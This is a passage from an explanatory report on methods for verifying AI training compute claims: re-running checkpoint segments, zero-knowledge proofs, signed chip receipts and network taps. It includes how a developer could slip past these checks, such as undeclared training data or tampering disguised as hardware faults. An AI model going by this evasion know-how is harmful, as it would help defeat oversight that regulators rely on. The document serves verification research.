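| Less data than declared | The sampled text shows too little improvement, even with only 5% of a segment missing |
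| More data than declared | Re-running the segment gives different weights |

Only the last of these, leaving out training data, directly lowers the declared compute figure while keeping the rest of the record intact. The low-compute test misses it because the verifier can't sample text it doesn't know about. In the experiment, re-running a segment of training revealed undeclared data that added 50% more of the same kind of data, or 5% more of a different kind.

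A developer that added a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments would probably escape detection. This is a serious weakness when checking for copyrighted text or a hidden backdoor, but it matters less when verifying total compute. To hide half of a run, a developer would have to add data to most segments or a huge amount to a few. Almost any re-run would expose the first, and the second would make the weights change suspiciously fast. Small additions matter mainly when the true total is just above a threshold.

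The evidence comes from very small models. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a five-millionth of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters and found that the memory effect grows with model size, though it seems weaker near the end of training. They describe their tests as a first proposal and expect others to find new attacks, such as temporarily using smaller parameter updates than declared.

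### Why honest re-runs differ

Even when done honestly, two runs of the same training can end with slightly different weights because computers round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in whatever order the results arrive, and the resulting differences grow over many steps.

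The verifier therefore has to tolerate some difference between the declared and repeated checkpoints. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the two and divide it by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. A strict limit on this ratio would fail some honest developers, but loosening it would make it easier for dishonest developers to hide changes.

Developers can remove the differences instead. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records its rounding decisions. An auditor who follows those decisions gets identical results, even on a different type of chip. The method worked across three types of NVIDIA chip, both for fully training an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million.

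### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person holds two balls that are identical except that one is red and one is green. A friend wants to prove that the colours differ without saying which ball is which. The colour-blind person hides the balls, decides whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who couldn't see a difference would guess correctly half the time, so the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. The colour-blind person ends up convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

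For training, the statement to be proved would be something like "I have a model and data that match the hashes I published, and one training step on them gives a model that matches the next hash." Software turns the step into a very long list of small equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The proof is slow to produce but quick to check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked a proof of one training step in 7.6 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds.

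*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs that certify only some property of the training. One proof of the latter kind shows that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation this proof requires does not grow with the number of training steps, but the proof is useless for checking training compute, because a model trained for longer than declared could pass the same test.

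### A blueprint for pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that proofs could work for the largest pre-training runs. Their design uses proofs only for random samples of the work.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and a private description of the model. During training, the chips hash intermediate results from every layer, while devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between machines. The developer would find it hard to invent a training run that matched both sets of hashes. Later, an auditor picks a step, a set of intermediate results from that step and random entries in that set. The developer repeats that part of the step and proves that the chosen entries are correct. If the auditor picks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error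 that affects 1% of the set is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20.

The design could check a training compute figure directly. Each proof would include a running count of operations, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the count passed the declared maximum. The auditor would also look for the main ways to exceed that maximum secretly:

- If the model is larger than declared, its weights or its layer outputs won't fit the published hashes.
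- If training takes more steps than declared, the network devices record too many exchanges.
- If the developer uses α times as much data as declared, a random check misses the extra data with probability 1/α, so Q checks find it with probability 1 − (1/α)^Q.

If the developer of a run like Llama 3.1 405B declared 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, a lie that the concordance check can miss, α would be 15.6/4 = 3.9, and four checks would have a 99.6% chance of exposing the lie. If the run used only 10% more data than declared, the auditor would need 49 checks for a 99% chance of exposing it.

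The paper claims a single-digit percentage overhead, though its tables give about 2% to 10%. On a $100 million training run, that is $2 million to $10 million. Most of this overhead comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured that part on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight H100s, where training slowed by 1.6% with 2,048-token texts and 8.2% with 8,192-token texts. The largest runs usually also split individual layers across chips, and the standard software for doing that in a fixed order loses at least 64% of the speed of the connection between chips. The researchers expect a custom program to solve this, but nobody has built it. The researchers estimated most of the other overhead rather than measuring it.

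### How the cost compares with other proofs

The blueprint cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the run itself. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, so proving that run would take about 1.5 × 10^13 GPU-hours, or about 88 years on all the world's AI chips.

Other researchers have proved much smaller pieces of work. In the table, an adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while the rest of the model stays fixed.

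| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of adapter training on a model with 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds on one A100 |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of adapter training on 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the adapter's size |
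| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled entries from every layer of one full step, for Llama 3.1 405B | An estimated 7 hours on 1,024 chips |

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long proofs of training would take for 14 model sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. For each model, it adds up the times measured for individual operations on artificial data, rather than timing a proof of a complete training run.

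The blueprint keeps overhead low more by sampling than by faster proofs. At $2 per GPU-hour, proving one full training step costs about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The researchers suggest ten full-step proofs and thousands of smaller ones, for about $326,000. They estimate that checking only the compute total would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

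They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. The schedule depends on progress with 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of a full language model in the number formats that chips use, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. If that turned out to be impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the system.

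Ordinary hardware faults are another open problem. Chips silently make an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so a run as long as Meta's would contain roughly 300 to 3,000 errors. An auditor would have to distinguish these from cheating, and a cheat could try to make its changes look like faults.

The design is also limited to dense models trained in a single data centre. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 or Beam, the developer would also have to prove which experts the router chose for each token.

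### Chips that sign receipts

A trustworthy chip could report what it did by issuing a receipt after each job, signed with a secret key stored inside the chip. The receipt would contain hashes of the code, the starting model, the input data and the result, and perhaps a count of operations. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the receipt came from that chip and that nobody had altered it.

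Some AI chips already have security features that could support this, such as checks on the software they load. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examine. But a state may not trust chips designed or made by a rival or by a company in a rival's territory. Current chips may also be so insecure that they need replacing.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put the trusted part in a separate device next to the AI chip. The device would intercept the data chips exchange and check it against the declared work. Both sides could examine an open design before anyone built it. Baker and colleagues note that some external devices could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that agreeing on an open design internationally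 would take longer than the six to ten years they estimate for custom chips.

### Re-running work without a chip both sides trust

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes that rival states will never trust the same complex chip. The design relies instead on several devices that check one another.

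Network taps record hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the data behind them to an isolated set of computers inside its own building. These computers form at least three separate systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system repeats the work, and nothing leaves these computers unless the results agree.

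Large models need fast chips, which are too complex to inspect fully. Each side would therefore use a simple, trusted device to give a fast chip the inputs but not the developer's claimed result. Without that result, a compromised chip would have no basis for choosing a false answer that matched it. The two sides would need to jointly inspect only simple optical parts, such as fused glass fibres that split a signal so that each side receives the same data.

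Repeating a run exactly requires a record of everything that affects rounding. For inference, that includes the type of chip, the software, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests each pass handled. Using such a record, Cankaya has exactly reproduced results from a 4-billion-parameter model without forcing the original chips to use a slower calculation.

The taps suit inference better than training, because chips that train together exchange far more data. Verifying a large training run would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on much faster connections. Nobody has built the complete system, but Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

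Cankaya also doubts that a compute total, or the split between training and inference, is enough to catch secret AI development. The design would record evidence of each forward pass, so a verifier could also check which model ran and what it was doing.

### A total with three sources

Suppose a company downloads a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It spends another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, including generating rollouts, and buys private synthetic text that took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. If all of this counts, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. The table shows what each method could confirm if it worked as designed.

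| Method | Reinforcement learning | Inherited base model | Outside synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and re-running | Updates, and rollouts if the developer keeps enough detail | Only with the original developer's transcript | Amount of text, not the compute behind it |
| Proof of training data | No | Only with the original developer's transcript | Amount of text, not the compute behind it |
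| Zero-knowledge blueprint | Not yet | Only if the original developer proved its run too | Amount of text, not the compute behind it |
| Signed receipts | Yes, if every chip issues them | Only with the original developer's receipts | Only with the seller's receipts |
| Network taps and isolated re-running | Yes, with taps on both the generation and training clusters | Only with taps at the original developer | Only with taps at the seller |

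Reinforcement learning breaks the data-based protection against false transcripts, because the model generates its training data during the run, so the developer can't hash that data in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest recording the random numbers used for each rollout, so that the same model would generate the same text again. They would start with tasks that a fixed program can score, such as mathematics and code. In systems like Cursor's, where the model can change partway through a rollout, the record would also have to show when it changed.

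Receipts and taps could help distinguish rollouts from answers to customers, which power measurements can't do. If the hash of some generated text also appears among the inputs to a training step, the text went into training. Rejected rollouts never reach a training step, though, so the developer would have to identify them separately.

Verifying all the compute behind an inherited model requires a transcript from each developer that trained it. The company's transcript would begin with the downloaded weights, and their hash would have to match that of the final weights in the original developer's transcript. If the original developer kept no transcript, the verifier could confirm the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the company added but would have to estimate the other 6 × 10^24 from published figures.

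The purchased text is the smallest part of this total, but if the true base figure is slightly lower, say 5.8 × 10^24, whether the model is above the threshold depends on the compute used to generate that text. A hash of the delivered text doesn't show the size of the seller's model or how many samples the seller discarded, so the verifier would need records from the seller's chips.
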